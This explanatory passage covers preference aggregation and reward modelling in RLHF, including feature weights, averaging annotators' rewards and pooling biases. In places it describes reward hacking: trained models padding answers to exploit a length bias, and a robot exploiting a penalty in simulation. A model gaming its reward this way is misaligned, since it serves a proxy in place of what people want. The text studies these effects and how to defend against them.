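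It is safer to report the groups' choices than their tastes, for instance that on these 100 pairs, which everyone judged, one group chose the longer response 73% of the time and the other group 27%. This doesn't require naming features or estimating their weights, but it doesn't explain why the groups chose differently.

### Averaging rewards over people

Sometimes one model has to serve everybody. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, a weighted sum of people's rewards is the only way to combine them that always ranks responses consistently with people's choices. A rule that maximises the lowest reward, for example, has no definite answer, because adding 10 to all of one person's rewards can change who is worst off without changing any choices. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights, which means maximising the average reward.

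Estimating the average appeal of responses like those in the data doesn't require separating features from tastes, because average appeal is part of the composite parameter. A developer does need to separate them before averaging the fitted weights and training a language model on the resulting reward. The length weights of groups A and B average to 0, so the averaged reward is the same for every response. The developer would see a conflict of values, although both groups agree completely in preferring more correct responses. If 70% of annotators are in group A, the average weight is 0.4, and the trained model pads its answers for everyone.

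False differences in consistency also distort the average of annotators' rewards. Two annotators with the same tastes had length weights of 0.80 and 0.20 only because correctness varied more in the second annotator's pairs. When their rewards are averaged, the first annotator counts four times as much as the second.

When taste differences are hidden, the damage depends on whether the features are equally accurate for all annotators. If half of annotators have a weight of +2 on caveats and half have −2, the correct average is 0. The average stays at 0 if errors in the feature shrink all the weights by the same factor. But if the feature is right in 90% of the pairs judged by people who like caveats and 75% of those judged by people who dislike them, the fitted weights are +1.42 and −0.80, which average +0.31. The language model will then add caveats because the feature is more accurate for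 the people who like them.

Pooling all the labels instead of averaging personal rewards introduces its own bias. Aouad and colleagues show that if feature differences follow a bell curve, the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of people's weight vectors, with each person counting in proportion to the average variance of their choices. People with strong preferences choose more predictably, so they count for less. If one person prefers a response by 1 unit and another by 4, the variances of their choices on that pair are 0.20 and 0.02. In a simulation with artificial annotators modelled on real people, standard training disagreed with the population's average preference on 12% of pairs, compared with 8% for Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator.

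In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of reader gives long, medium and short summaries rewards of 4, 1 and 0, a second gives them 0, 1 and 4, and a third gives them 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so a pooled model ranks it first. In another of their examples, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of two others, even with unlimited data.

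### When prediction is enough

A developer can reasonably argue that a deployed system only needs to predict what people will choose, not explain why, if it picks among a few responses from the same language model, for the same kinds of people asking the same kinds of questions. If group A only asks about maths, and longer solutions remain more correct, "likes long responses" predicts the group's choices as well as the true reason does.

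The reply gets weaker as the system chooses from more responses. If response lengths follow a bell curve, the longest of four responses is on average about 1 standard deviation above the mean length, and the longest of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above it. The training data may contain almost no responses that long. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) reports that a reward model designed to resist such biases selected better and shorter responses than a standard one.

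Tien and colleagues tried one version of a safeguard that penalizes the system for leaving the training data. In their simulations, it made the results worse because the robot also found ways to exploit the penalty. RLHF uses a different penalty, so this result may not carry over, but it is a reason to test such a safeguard before relying on it.

Collecting new labels is a better defence. Suppose the system starts padding its answers for group A, and the developer asks group A to compare padded answers with unpadded ones that are equally correct. Group A chooses the padded answer half the time. If these pairs make up half of the new training data, and all pairs differ by one unit of length, the longer response wins 62% of the time overall and the fitted weight on length falls from 1 to 0.47. If the new pairs are the only training data, the weight falls to 0. The system stops padding, although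 the developer still doesn't know that people want correctness.

This works only if, after each round of training, someone collects labels on what the system now writes from the people it now serves. It also cannot justify a description of a group's tastes, since that description is a claim about those tastes whether or not anyone builds a system on it.
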